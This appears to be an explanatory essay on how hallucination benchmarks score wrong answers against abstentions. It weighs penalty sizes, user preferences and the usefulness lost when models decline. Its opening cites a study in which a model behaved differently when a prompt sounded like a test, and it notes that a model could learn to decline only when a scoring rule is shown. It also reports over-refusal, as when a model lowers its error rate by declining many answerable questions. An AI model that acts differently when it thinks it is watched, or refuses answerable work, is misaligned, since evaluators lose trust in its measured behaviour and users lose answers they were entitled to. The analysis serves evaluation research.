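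Some evidence suggests that less precise instructions also work. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks with differently worded prompts. The model made fewer confident errors but hedged more when the prompt praised caution, and gave shorter, riskier answers when it praised competence.

The same study also found that prompts that sounded like a test made the model write longer reasoning and follow answer-only instructions less often, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. A scoring rule at the end of a question makes it sound like a test, so a model could learn to decline when it sees such a rule and keep guessing when a user asks the same question without one. To check for this, testers would also need to measure the model's behavior without a stated rule.

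#### No single penalty fits every question

Kalai and colleagues give the example of elevator capacity. Inventing a capacity limit is more dangerous than inventing the meaning of an acronym, and overstating the limit on an elevator sign is worse than making a small mistake in a student's revision notes. A single penalty for all errors ignores these differences. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero is consistent with that order, so the rules don't determine whether the penalty should be 0.1 or 100.

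For some tasks, the right penalty for a wrong answer may be close to zero. Artificial Analysis contrasts factual questions, where a model should never make something up, with coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work. A wrong answer does less harm whenever the user can check it quickly.

Testers who tell the model the scoring rule can run the same questions at several penalties for wrong answers and see whether it declines more as the penalty rises. If they publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can also apply their own penalty, as in the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. But rescoring published results shows only how the model behaves by default, not whether it can adjust to a different penalty.

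#### Whether people prefer confident answers

A developer might worry that customers will stop using a chatbot that often says "I don't know". WildBench's grading scale reflects a similar view, because it ranks unhelpful responses below flawed ones. But the test's designers wrote the scale and language models apply it, so it doesn't measure what users want. Kalai and colleagues don't measure user preferences either.

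Even a careful survey of user ratings could be misleading. A person who asks for an unfamiliar birthday can't tell a false date from a true one, and may rate both above an abstention. Training a model on such ratings would reward guessing even more than an accuracy test does, since a wrong guess would earn as much credit as a correct one. Ratings collected after people learn which answers were false would be better evidence, because users might change their view once they discover an error.

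A model could also give its best guess and say how unsure it is, which might satisfy users who want some answer. Kalai and colleagues agree that tests should allow this kind of hedging, but they warn that some people ignore expressions of low confidence and that withholding the answer may be safer in those cases.

#### Whether declining makes a model less useful

On a test that penalizes errors, declining too often also lowers a model's score, although less visibly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining earns 0, a model that is 90% sure of an answer gives up 0.8 points on average by declining. A model that declines every question scores zero, and any model that can recognize even a few of its correct answers should be able to score higher.

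The hallucination rate has no such safeguard, since a model can bring it to zero by declining every question. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience in September 2026, at 1%.

How much usefulness a model loses also depends on which questions it declines. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of SimpleQA questions by default. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy rose by 9 points, so roughly a quarter of the withheld answers would have been correct. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, declining those questions was better on average, but a user who could easily check the answers might have wanted to see them.

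Under high penalties, this loss of coverage is worthwhile only for a model that reliably separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. On the AA-Omniscience figures above, a penalty of 9 would give Claude Fable 5.1 a score of about −130, far below the score of a program that always declines. Gemini 4 Carbon would still score about 18 while giving definite answers to nearly two-thirds of the questions.
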